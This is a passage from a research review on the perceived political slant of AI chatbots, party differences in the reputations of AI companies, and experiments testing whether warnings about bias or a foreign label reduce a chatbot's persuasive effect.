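Both parties could also believe that all AI is "woke", but that would not explain the gap between OpenAI's models and Google's in the blind ratings. The Post's test, which does not depend on readers' impressions, puts the two companies in the same order.

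An answer that readers and testers agree leans left may still be accurate. If a model says that human activity is warming the climate, many Americans would place that answer on the left, and so might a journalist sorting arguments by party, but it is also the scientific consensus. The Decoder raises this objection to the Post's test, noting that the right-leaning position on some of the test's topics conflicts with the scientific evidence. Hall similarly worries that readers may perceive a correct answer as partisan.

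This defence covers only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans support. Facts alone can't settle whether the state should execute murderers, and a model that gives only one side leaves out arguments that many reasonable people accept.

AI graders cannot yet settle whether readers are right, because Hall and Grimmer found that such graders predict human slant ratings poorly. The Swedish, Vetto and CITP results all depend on AI graders. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two people to code independently, but had not finished that check when they published. The CITP researchers used graders from two companies, which protects against errors specific to one company's model but not against errors that both models share. The blind human ratings are better evidence than any of these results of how an answer comes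 across. They are weaker evidence of what an answer leaves out, because readers may not notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

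## Which party do people associate with the AI companies?

By 2026 Republicans had a higher opinion of most AI companies than Democrats did, even though readers in both parties saw most of the companies' models as left-leaning. In a debate, a judge may therefore associate a heading such as "ChatGPT, by OpenAI" with one party and the text under it with the other.

### The Axios Harris Poll

The most detailed evidence on the companies' standing with each party comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 Americans which companies had the best and worst reputations, and the 100 named most often went into a second survey. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, 18,523 people rated companies they knew on qualities such as trust and character. Harris combined each company's ratings, from about 325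 people, into one score (The Harris Poll, 2026).

The party gap is the difference between a company's scores among Republicans and Democrats. Axios (2025) gives the example of the grocery chain Trader Joe's, which scored 82.9 among Democrats and 81.1 among Republicans, a gap of 1.8 points toward Democrats.

OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios also reports widening gaps for Meta and for X, Elon Musk's social network, without giving figures, and The Washington Times (2026) adds that both leaned Republican. Axios doesn't list Google among the companies with a widening gap. Giles (2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, had a "very good" score overall and that respondents viewed X and Meta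 less favourably.

Among the ten best-rated companies, the average party gap was only 2.3 points, according to Axios. A 12-point gap is much larger, but the comparison is a little unfair because a company that one party dislikes will rarely make the top ten.

The party scores are also less precise than the overall scores. If about 100 of the 325 raters came from each party, and individual ratings typically varied by 20 points, chance could move a gap by 5 or 6 points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap would still be real, but the 1-point gaps for Anthropic and for OpenAI in 2024 could each reflect a modest lead with either party.

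Harris also changed its scoring between the two readings. In 2024 people rated companies on nine dimensions (Axios, 2024). For 2026 Harris dropped four attributes, including "Values" and "Good Causes", and added "Relevance". Axios reports that overall scores differ by an average of 0.1 points between the old and new models, but opposite shifts in the two parties' ratings could cancel out in the overall scores.

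The new scoring is unlikely to have produced the whole shift, because a second poll found a similar one. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the Republican figure had fallen to 53% and the Democratic one had risen to 65%. As with OpenAI, the parties went from near agreement to a 12-point gap, but the matching number is a coincidence because Pew's gap is a difference in percentages and OpenAI's is a difference in scores.

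On average, more Democrats trust AI brands than distrust them, though the margin is smaller than among Republicans. The polling firm Morning Consult tracks this margin as net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that Democrats' net trust, averaged over ten AI brands, fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Another chart in the same report puts Democrats at 10.9 for March and April together, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Either figure contradicts the Washington Times's claim that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies.

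### Liking a company is not the same as placing it on the right

None of these polls asked people which party they associate with a company. No published poll appears to have asked Americans to place ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by name on the left or right. The Harris gap shows who likes OpenAI, but Democrats could like it less without thinking of it as Republican.

Worries about jobs could also explain why some Democrats rate OpenAI poorly. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. A Democrat who fears for her job may give OpenAI a low rating because it is the best-known AI company, whatever she thinks of its politics.

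Anthropic's small gap counts against the idea that worry about AI explains everything, since Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI. However, people rated only companies they knew, so the two companies' raters probably differed. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters, in which 74% had heard of OpenAI and 47% of Anthropic. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. The Republicans who rated it may follow technology more closely and like AI more than most people do.

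The closest poll question on political association comes from a Morning Consult survey for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. A majority of registered voters said they were concerned about President Trump's close relationships with companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). But the question described the relationships as close, so the result can't show how many people would have made the connection unprompted.

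### Where the political reputations came from

Before 2024, the usual complaint about technology companies was that they were too progressive. Axios' *More companies viewed as liberal as public sentiment shifts* (2024) counted 41 left-leaning and 19 right-leaning companies in that year's Harris ranking. The Trump administration made the same complaint about AI. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology.

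The order names no developer. One of its examples, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, including popes and Vikings, resembles an incident with Google's Gemini that Brookings describes. News readers could therefore have come to see either AI in general or Gemini in particular as left-wing.

Meanwhile, technology executives were moving closer to Trump. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to the 2025 inaugural fund, according to *AI and Politics* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Spartan Echo. Researchers have since used his donations as a treatment in experiments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited sums for political campaigning), on September 12, 2025, according to Everything-PR (2026), which cites Federal Election Commission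 filings. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported the combined $25 million on January 2.

The donations prompted a boycott. QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, took off in early February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026). Futurism reports that its organisers accused OpenAI's leaders of "cozying up to Trump". They also objected to the chatbot's effects on mental health and to an immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-powered recruitment tool. These complaints do not include a claim that ChatGPT's answers lean right. OpenAI says the gifts were personal and that the company itself has not given to any super PAC.

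It is hard to say how far the boycott spread. The organisers claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-February and later more than 2.5 million, but nobody independent seems to have checked those numbers. OpenAI's net trust among all adults fell by 2.2 points in the year to April 2026, less than Meta AI's or xAI's. If millions of people had turned against OpenAI over the donations, its score would probably have fallen more than theirs. Democrats' trust in AI brands had also started falling before the press reported the donations in January, so the donations may have reinforced an existing shift.

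Anthropic acquired the opposite reputation much faster. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" in a post that Fox News quotes, and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. Fox News also listed Anthropic staff who had worked for Democrats, donations to Democrats by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several Republicans the company had hired.

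Less than two weeks after Trump's post, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters which side they took:

| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

These answers differ sharply from the 1-point gap in the Harris poll, partly because 14 of the 19 days of Harris's fieldwork came before Trump's post. The questions also differ, since a Republican may think Hegseth was right about weapons and still regard Anthropic as a well-run company. The party names probably contributed too. Shortly before the dispute peaked, a survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, found that 67% of Americans thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even when the government disagrees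 (ITIF (2026)). A majority that large probably included many Republicans, few of whom sided with Anthropic once the choice was between the company and Trump's defense secretary.

### When the name and the text point to different parties

Executives courted the administration in 2025, but the Brookings researchers found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. The table shows how readers perceived unlabeled answers alongside what people may have heard about the companies.

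| Developer | Answers without names | What the name may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left-leaning in 2025 and 2026 | Gifts to Trump's super PAC; better liked by Republicans |
| Anthropic | Liberal-leaning in 2026 | "Woke", according to Trump; almost no party gap in early 2026 |
| Google | Near neutral in 2025, liberal-leaning in 2026 | The historical pictures; no clear party |
| Meta | Liberal-leaning in 2026 | Party gap widening towards Republicans |
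| xAI | Left-leaning in late summer 2025, not liberal-leaning in 2026 | Musk's campaign against "woke" AI |

The conflict was sharpest for Grok in 2025, when its answers got the most left-leaning ratings even though, as Free Systems notes, Musk had vowed to make it politically neutral. Similarly, Gab advertises its model Arya as having conservative principles, but in the Washington Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder.

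Suppose a debater built on OpenAI's model argues for a large rise in the minimum wage. Without a label, the text would probably sound left-wing to most American judges, and a Democrat might like it for that reason. If it is labeled "OpenAI", a Democrat who supports QuitGPT has a reason to distrust it, while a Republican who admires the company may be more open to it. The label would then shrink the difference between the two judges.

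Naming the chatbot could just as easily widen the difference, because the company and its chatbot have separate reputations. In Morning Consult's tracking, American adults' net trust was 18 for ChatGPT and about 9 for OpenAI. A Republican who has read news reports about ChatGPT's left-wing answers, but has never heard of Greg Brockman, would take the name as confirming what he suspected from the text. Labeling a debater "ChatGPT" may therefore affect readers differently from labeling it "OpenAI".

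The label would mean nothing to many judges. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, 15% of voters had heard of xAI, although more would surely have recognised Grok or Musk. Laughlin reports that 73% of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, compared with 80% for xAI and 44% for OpenAI. A label can only influence judges who know something about the name, so it could strongly affect a few politically attentive judges and leave the average verdict almost unchanged.

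Those judges' associations can also change while the transcript stays the same. Suppose an experimenter had shown Republicans a debate with one side labelled "Claude, by Anthropic" in January 2026, then shown the same transcript to a new group in mid-March. Between the two sessions, the president had called the company radical left, and some of the March group would have known it. If the March group gave Claude's arguments less weight, the experimenter might conclude that Republicans distrust Claude, even though the January group had not. She could guard against this by asking each group, after the verdict, which party they associate with the developer.

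## Does believing that a model is biased reduce trust and persuasion?

In an experiment that Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University ran in the winter of 2025–26, ChatGPT persuaded Americans about a quarter less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. The warning also slightly lowered their trust in chatbots. Surveys and an earlier persuasion study are weaker evidence because they measured people's existing beliefs about AI's neutrality without trying to change them.

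### Surveys of trust in AI

In June 2026, Sean Westwood told the Washington Post that "Both Democrats and Republicans don't trust AI to be neutral." The article, which Jewish World Review reprinted, gives figures from his lab's March 2026 survey on how many people use AI for news, but not on how many trust it to be neutral.

*Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) provides indirect evidence from an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. Only 12% trusted political information from AI chatbots at least most of the time, compared with 37% for traditional media, and more than half almost never trusted chatbots. Trust in chatbots was similar across parties, at about one in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents, whereas Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to trust traditional media.

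In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics. The article also reports that 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted AI "a great deal". These shares probably include people who trusted it only somewhat, since otherwise very few voters would have given that answer.

Both polls measure something broader than perceived slant, since a person can distrust a chatbot because it makes things up. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) reports a question about neutrality itself, in which 39% said generative AI was not a neutral tool, 35% said it was, and 26% were unsure. But the "not neutral" option referred to built-in assumptions, which need not favour a party. Westwood's further remark, that people are keeping AI out of their voting decisions, is better supported.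 In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots than Democrats do, and that slant goes against their views. If perceived slant were the main reason for distrust, Republicans should also trust chatbots less, but polls don't show this. Something else, such as Democrats' growing distrust of AI companies, may offset the effect of slant, but national averages can't separate the two effects.

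Even a clear correlation between seeing bias and distrusting AI would not show that seeing bias causes the distrust. Distrust may instead lead people to see bias. For example, someone who distrusts chatbots because one gave her bad medical advice may then tell a pollster that they are politically biased too.

Stray and colleagues expect the hostile media effect to apply to AI answers too. People with strong opinions are the most prone to this effect, and they are presumably also hard to persuade. A researcher would then find that people who see bias resist persuasion, even if seeing bias had no effect on persuasion.

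### Goel's study of beliefs about neutrality

Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, found no link between people's belief in AI's objectivity and how much it persuaded them. They recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants discussed the belief for up to five rounds with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

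GPT-4o wrote every reply, but participants were told they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert, or another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants became less certain of their false beliefs under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate statement. The expert label made the conversation more persuasive than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

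Goel and colleagues also measured how objective and knowledgeable participants thought AI was. If ChatGPT persuades people because they see it as neutral, those who rated AI as more objective should have changed their minds more, but the researchers found no sign of this. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, her account of the study, Goel (2025) concluded that the content probably mattered more than its apparent source.

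Her conclusion about the labels is causal because the researchers chose the labels, but the finding on neutrality isn't. Participants brought their own opinions of AI, and those who thought it objective probably differed from the others in other ways. Such differences can hide an effect as well as create one. For example, people who think ChatGPT is neutral may use it more and may already have heard its best arguments. They would then be less likely to be persuaded further, which could cancel out any advantage the chatbot gained from seeming neutral.

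A general opinion about objectivity is also different from the belief that a chatbot favours the other party, which few people may have held firmly in mid-2025. Several months later, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most of their control group still had no strong opinion on ChatGPT's politics. Goel warned that AI could become less persuasive if public trust declined, either in general or within particular groups.

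### The experiment with warnings

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested that possibility by changing what people believed about ChatGPT. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for party, age and sex. Respondents first saw pairs of statements on six economic topics. Each pair contained a popular misconception and the view of most academic economists. Respondents picked the statement they agreed with and rated how strongly they agreed, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

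Besides the claim that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, the misconceptions were:

- that the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does
- that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens
- that trade deficits are bad because they cost factories and jobs
- that tax cuts pay for themselves
- that buying American-made products makes the country wealthier

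Of the initial pool, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of these. The final sample was 2,144 people, and the researchers randomly gave each of them one of the misconceptions they held as a topic. They told respondents that they would discuss it with ChatGPT, and then randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- **No message.** Respondents saw only a waiting screen.
- **Undirected warning.** They read that developers try to reduce bias in AI systems but that some limitations remain, and that they should treat the answers as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues.
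- **Light out-party warning.** Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, which could bias it against conservative positions. Democrats read the mirror image, about cable news, X and conservative websites.
- **Strong out-party warning.** Respondents read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and his recent criticism of their party, and saw him with Trump.

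The researchers used only true statements and real photographs, and could make Altman look like a Democrat or a Republican by choosing which facts to present. A company's partisan reputation may therefore depend a good deal on which stories a person has read.

Each respondent had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The chatbot was instructed to persuade the respondent of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Respondents then answered the original question again, and the researchers scored anyone who had switched to the economists' statement as 0.

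| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Undirected warning | – | None detected |
| Light out-party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong out-party warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The percentages compare each fall with the fall in the group that saw no message. For the strong warning, (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.28, so the chatbot lost 28% of its effect. The margins are wide, at 16% to 40% for the strong warning and 9% to 35% for the light one. They overlap so much that the experiment can't show that adding Altman made any difference.

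The light warning also said that skewed data "may cause" slanted answers, while the strong one said that it did cause them. If there is a real gap between the two, it could come from the firmer wording and not from Altman's politics.

The undirected warning helps to rule out the explanation that any cautionary message makes people more guarded. Respondents who read it ended up only 0.03 points more attached to their misconception than people who saw no message. A small general effect remains possible, because the uncertainty on that figure allows for a loss of persuasion of up to about 0.2 points, a sixth of the chatbot's effect. But both out-party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one did.

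The warnings also made complete changes of mind less common. DiGiuseppe and Robison counted a full reversal when someone who had agreed at least moderately with a misconception ended up either not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' statement. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning.

The drop in reversals probably explains most of the lost persuasion. Everyone who reversed started at 2 or higher on the 0–4 scale and ended at 0, so each moved at least 2 points. Twelve fewer reversals per 100 people would reduce average movement by about 0.25 points or more, out of a total loss of 0.34. This suggests that, rather than slightly reducing everyone's movement, the warning mainly kept some people from changing sides, which is the movement that matters when someone has to choose between two answers.

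### Whether the warnings changed perceived slant

The out-party warnings changed how people perceived ChatGPT's slant. At the end of the survey, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked everyone whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. Among people who had seen no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. Both out-party warnings made people in both parties more likely to think it was biased against their own party, and the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

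Between 76% and 80% of respondents correctly recalled which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. Some of the others had presumably skimmed the message. If it had no effect on them, its effect on people who read it was larger than the averages show.

Democrats in the experiment read that ChatGPT leaned right, although readers of both parties had rated the answers of OpenAI's models as left-leaning in blind surveys. They still discounted ChatGPT about as much as Republicans did, and the point estimate was somewhat larger for Democrats. Telling people that a model is biased can therefore make it less persuasive even when the claim conflicts with how blind readers see the model's text. After the experiment, the researchers told respondents that the evidence on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

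However, the warnings may have done more than change beliefs about bias. Reading about Hitler or seeing a disliked politician could make people angry, and angry people may be harder to persuade whatever they think of the chatbot. The light warning mentioned no politician and had nearly the same effect, which is some evidence against this explanation. But it named the opposing political camp, so it could also have stirred some party loyalty.

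### Trust after the conversation

The strong warning lowered people's opinion of ChatGPT and, to a lesser degree, of chatbots in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison report these changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The last column shows where the typical person who read the strong warning would rank among people who saw no message, if the answers followed a bell curve.

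| Outcome | Change after the strong warning (standard deviations) | Rank of the typical warned person (50th = no change) |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot seemed | −0.31 | 38th percentile |
| Support for politicians using AI to learn about policy | −0.24 | 41st percentile |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's own opinions | −0.20 | 42nd percentile |
| Trust in chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 | 46th percentile |

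General trust changed least. The question asked about reliable information from "artificial intelligence chatbots, like ChatGPT" on any topic the respondent cared about. A person who now thinks ChatGPT is politically biased may still trust it on recipes or spreadsheets. Support for politicians using AI fell more, which fits this interpretation, since bias matters more there.

It is unclear whether lower trust made people harder to persuade. Respondents answered these questions after the conversation, and people who have just been persuaded by a chatbot have a reason to rate it highly. Part of the drop in trust may therefore have come from the failure to persuade. The trust figure does account for how much each person trusted AI before the warning.

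Trust can also fall without any loss of persuasion. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people. Warning participants about AI sources in advance lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but a misleading article written by AI influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. Pointing out the errors afterwards reduced the article's influence. Together with the failure of DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning, the weak effect of the advance warning suggests that general doubts about AI do little to protect people from a particular argument. A warning that the AI favours the other party seems to have more effect.

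### Dismissing the argument or arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison looked at people's behavior in the conversation to choose between the two main explanations for the lost persuasion: quick dismissal of the source and motivated reasoning. People who have dismissed the chatbot would be expected to write short replies and dismiss its evidence. People defending their party may also dismiss evidence, but they would be expected to write more and raise more objections.

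Word counts were easy to obtain, but to measure how argumentative and how dismissive respondents were, the researchers used an AI model, GPT-5 mini, as a judge. It read two conversations at a time and decided in which one the person was more argumentative, meaning that they challenged the chatbot, demanded justification or offered counterarguments. Grading the 2,000 transcripts one by one on a scale would have been unreliable, because a judge's idea of a "7" tends to drift. The researchers paired every transcript with 15 others at random, so each took part in about 30 comparisons. They did the same for dismissiveness.

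A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. It works much like the rating system in chess. If person A has score *a* and person B has score *b*, the probability that the judge picks A is:

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the probability is about 73%. Fitting the model gives the scores that best match all the comparisons, along with the uncertainty in each score.

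Respondents who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw no message. The researchers found little evidence that the warnings made people disengage or become more dismissive. They conclude that the pattern best fits motivated reasoning.

The evidence against quick dismissal is fairly good, since people who have stopped paying attention don't usually write longer replies. The evidence for motivated reasoning is weaker. A careful person who has just learned that a source may be biased would also ask it for more justification, and GPT-5 mini would have classed that as argumentative. People may also argue more because the chatbot has not convinced them, in which case the longer replies would result from the lost persuasion rather than cause it.

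DiGiuseppe and Robison emphasize that people argued back more after the strong warning, but the light warning reduced persuasion almost as much. If arguing back alone explained the drop in persuasion, the light warning should have made people argue nearly as much.

### Who was affected

Motivated reasoning should be strongest among people with the most loyalty to protect. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore checked whether the warnings worked better on some respondents than on others:

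- **Party.** The effect was larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.40).
- **Strength of partisanship.** Strong partisans did not differ detectably from weak ones, and neither did people with more hostility towards the other party.
- **Prior trust in AI.** People who had trusted chatbots beforehand lost about as much persuasion as those who had not.
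- **Knowledge.** The effect did not depend on how much people said they knew about the topic.
- **Fit with the party line.** The warnings worked whether or not the misconception matched the position of the respondent's party.

These results do not show that the warnings affected everyone equally. The experiment was designed to detect an effect in the whole sample, with about 500 people in each group. The margin of error is about twice as large for a difference in effect between two halves of the sample. For the strong warning, that margin is roughly ±0.22 standard deviations, about the size of the entire effect. The experiment would probably have failed to detect a difference even if the warning had worked twice as well on strong partisans as on weak ones.

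DiGiuseppe and Robison's check on the party line also has a weakness, because they counted Republicans who think trade deficits are harmful as disagreeing with their party, although a Republican president was then raising tariffs partly to shrink those deficits.

People's prior trust in AI had no detectable influence, and neither did their prior views of its objectivity in Goel's study, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's out-party warnings did have an effect. Perhaps people rarely think about a chatbot's politics while using it, so their opinion matters only when something brings it to mind. The measured opinions may also have been too general to matter, since they concerned AI's reliability and not which party it favoured.

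### Slanted chatbots without a warning

Perceived slant seems to matter less when nobody warns people about it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans chatbots that checked political headlines. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of GPT-5.1 by restricting which news sites each could search and instructing each to express the matching political outlook. Participants saw a list of the outlets, such as Mother Jones for the left-leaning chatbot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, but the researchers did not tell them that either was biased.

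Participants rated their trust in each headline before and after talking to a chatbot. Their trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. The chatbot's perceived politics had no effect for false headlines, and made a difference for true ones only when the chatbot correctly confirmed a headline that was far from the reader's own politics. For example, a Republican reading a true headline that suited Democrats would gain less trust in it if the chatbot confirming it also seemed left-wing.

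This result is milder than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, perhaps because deciding whether to believe a headline is easier than giving up an opinion about the economy. The chatbots also opened with a verdict and cited sources, so participants had more to judge by than the chatbot's politics. But participants changed their ratings even when a chatbot was wrong.

Perceived bias can reduce a model's persuasiveness only if the model would otherwise persuade people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Republicans and Democrats discussed a political issue they chose with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers presented the chatbot as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other one, and had it either agree or disagree with them. None of the four combinations measurably shifted participants' positions, and a chatbot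 from their own party that disagreed with them was no more persuasive than one from the other party.

The subject matter probably explains why these results differ from those on economic misconceptions. Kim and colleagues let people pick issues that mattered to them, and many of these probably depended on values as well as facts. The experiment suggests that a short conversation may not change partisans' minds on such issues at all, whoever the chatbot claims to be, so it can't show whether they discount an out-party chatbot.

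### How far the result applies

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one short conversation and measured its effect immediately. They don't know whether people who read the warning would still have been harder to persuade a week later, or whether their suspicion would fade if they used ChatGPT every day.

The warning also came just before the conversation, when people were most likely to have it in mind. Someone who heard a politician call ChatGPT "woke" three months ago may not remember it when she asks about rent control. But repeated criticism from politicians she trusts might persuade her more than a paragraph in a survey, so the experiment could overstate or understate the effect of real political attacks.

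Unlike an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4.1 was also instructed to change the person's mind and to try to pass as human, although respondents already knew they were talking to ChatGPT. People may accept information they asked for more readily than an attempt to persuade them. The model's only information about each respondent was their answer to one question. CITP Blog found that personalised answers tilted slightly towards the user's own party, and in everyday use this tilt might make a warning about out-party bias harder to believe.

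On all six topics, the chatbot argued for the answer that most academic economists accept, so respondents who were persuaded less after reading an out-party warning kept more of their misconceptions. The same suspicion would have protected them if the chatbot had argued for something false, but DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test that.

The chatbot kept 72% of its effect even when people read the strong warning that it was biased against their party. More than a fifth of these people still reversed their view after three rounds of conversation with it.

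## When does a model's label or slant fail to put people off?

A chatbot can still persuade people who have some reason to distrust it. In one experiment, Americans were persuaded about as much by a chatbot they believed to be Chinese as by one they believed to be American. In another, Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the positions of chatbots that researchers had secretly slanted against their party. These results suggest limits to DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning of out-party bias cuts a chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. But some of the experiments that found no effect were too small to detect a loss of that size reliably.

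### A chatbot with a Chinese name

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether Americans resist an AI from a rival country. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of US adults matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 403. Each person gave an opinion on one of two statements, "Social Media Makes People Stupid" or "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security". The scale ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so nobody could choose the midpoint.

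Participants then read about a newly released language model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and both called the model state of the art. Everyone actually talked for three rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's position.

The chatbot persuaded people under both names. Participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8, on a scale where 100 means full agreement.

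Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese label did lower one kind of trust. Before the conversation, people reported less human-like trust in the Chinese model, meaning belief that it was honest and cared about its users. They reported just as much functionality trust, meaning belief that it was competent.

An ordinary significance test that finds no difference doesn't show that two groups are the same, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Liu and colleagues therefore added two other kinds of test:

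- An **equivalence test** starts from the smallest difference the researchers planned to detect, here 0.28 standard deviations, and asks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. A p-value below 0.05 means that they do.
- A **Bayes factor** compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 12 in favour of "no difference" means that the data are 12 times as likely if the label has no effect as if it has some effect.

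| Outcome | Difference between the labels (standard deviations) | Equivalence test (p) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like trust, before | 0.26 lower for the Chinese model | – | – |
| Functionality trust, before | 0.00 | .003 | 20.1 |
| Perceived objectivity, after | about 0.12 | .063 | 9.0 |
| Change in attitude | about 0.10 | .037 | 12.0 |
| Movement in what people wrote | 0.00 | .003 | 20.1 |
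| Concessions per turn | 0.04 fewer to the Chinese model | .010 | 18.4 |
| Counter-arguments per turn | 0.23 fewer against the Chinese model | .304 | 1.5 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the reported F statistics, which give the size of a difference but not its direction.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the label affected neither attitudes nor counter-arguing, but the evidence is much weaker for counter-arguing. There, a Bayes factor of 1.5 barely favours either hypothesis, and the equivalence test could not rule out a difference of 0.28. If there was a difference, it was in the opposite direction to the prediction, with people raising slightly fewer objections to the Chinese model. That gap was significant on its own (p = .019) but not after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, six of them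 to the Chinese model and four to the American one.

### How large a discount could this experiment have missed?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning left people 0.22 standard deviations more attached to their misconception than people who saw no message. Liu and colleagues' equivalence test on attitudes used wider bounds of 0.28, so it does not exclude a discount as large as the one from that partisan warning. Their Bayes factor does not exclude it either, because it compares no effect with a broad alternative that gives most of its weight to effects far larger than 0.22. It can therefore easily favor no effect when there is a small one.

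It is possible to estimate how often an experiment of this size would detect an effect of 0.22. The number of messages in each group implies 181 people with the American label and 222 with the Chinese one. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(1/181 + 1/222) ≈ 0.10

A difference counts as significant if it exceeds about 1.96 times its standard error, or 0.20. If the true effect is 0.22, the observed difference will exceed 0.20 about 59% of the time. Two groups of exactly 200 would give almost the same figure.

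Controlling for people's initial opinions removes some of the noise. DiGiuseppe and Robison's statistical model did this and explained about 16% of the variation in final opinions. A similar gain here would raise the chance of detecting an effect to about two-thirds. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a chance of about 95% because they had over 500 people per group.

Liu and colleagues were even less likely to detect a loss if the Chinese label reduced the chatbot's effect by the same share as the partisan warning did. A 28% loss from an average movement of 10.4 points is 2.9 points. Judging by the reported statistics, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the loss would be only 0.16 standard deviations. The experiment would have detected it less than 40% of the time.

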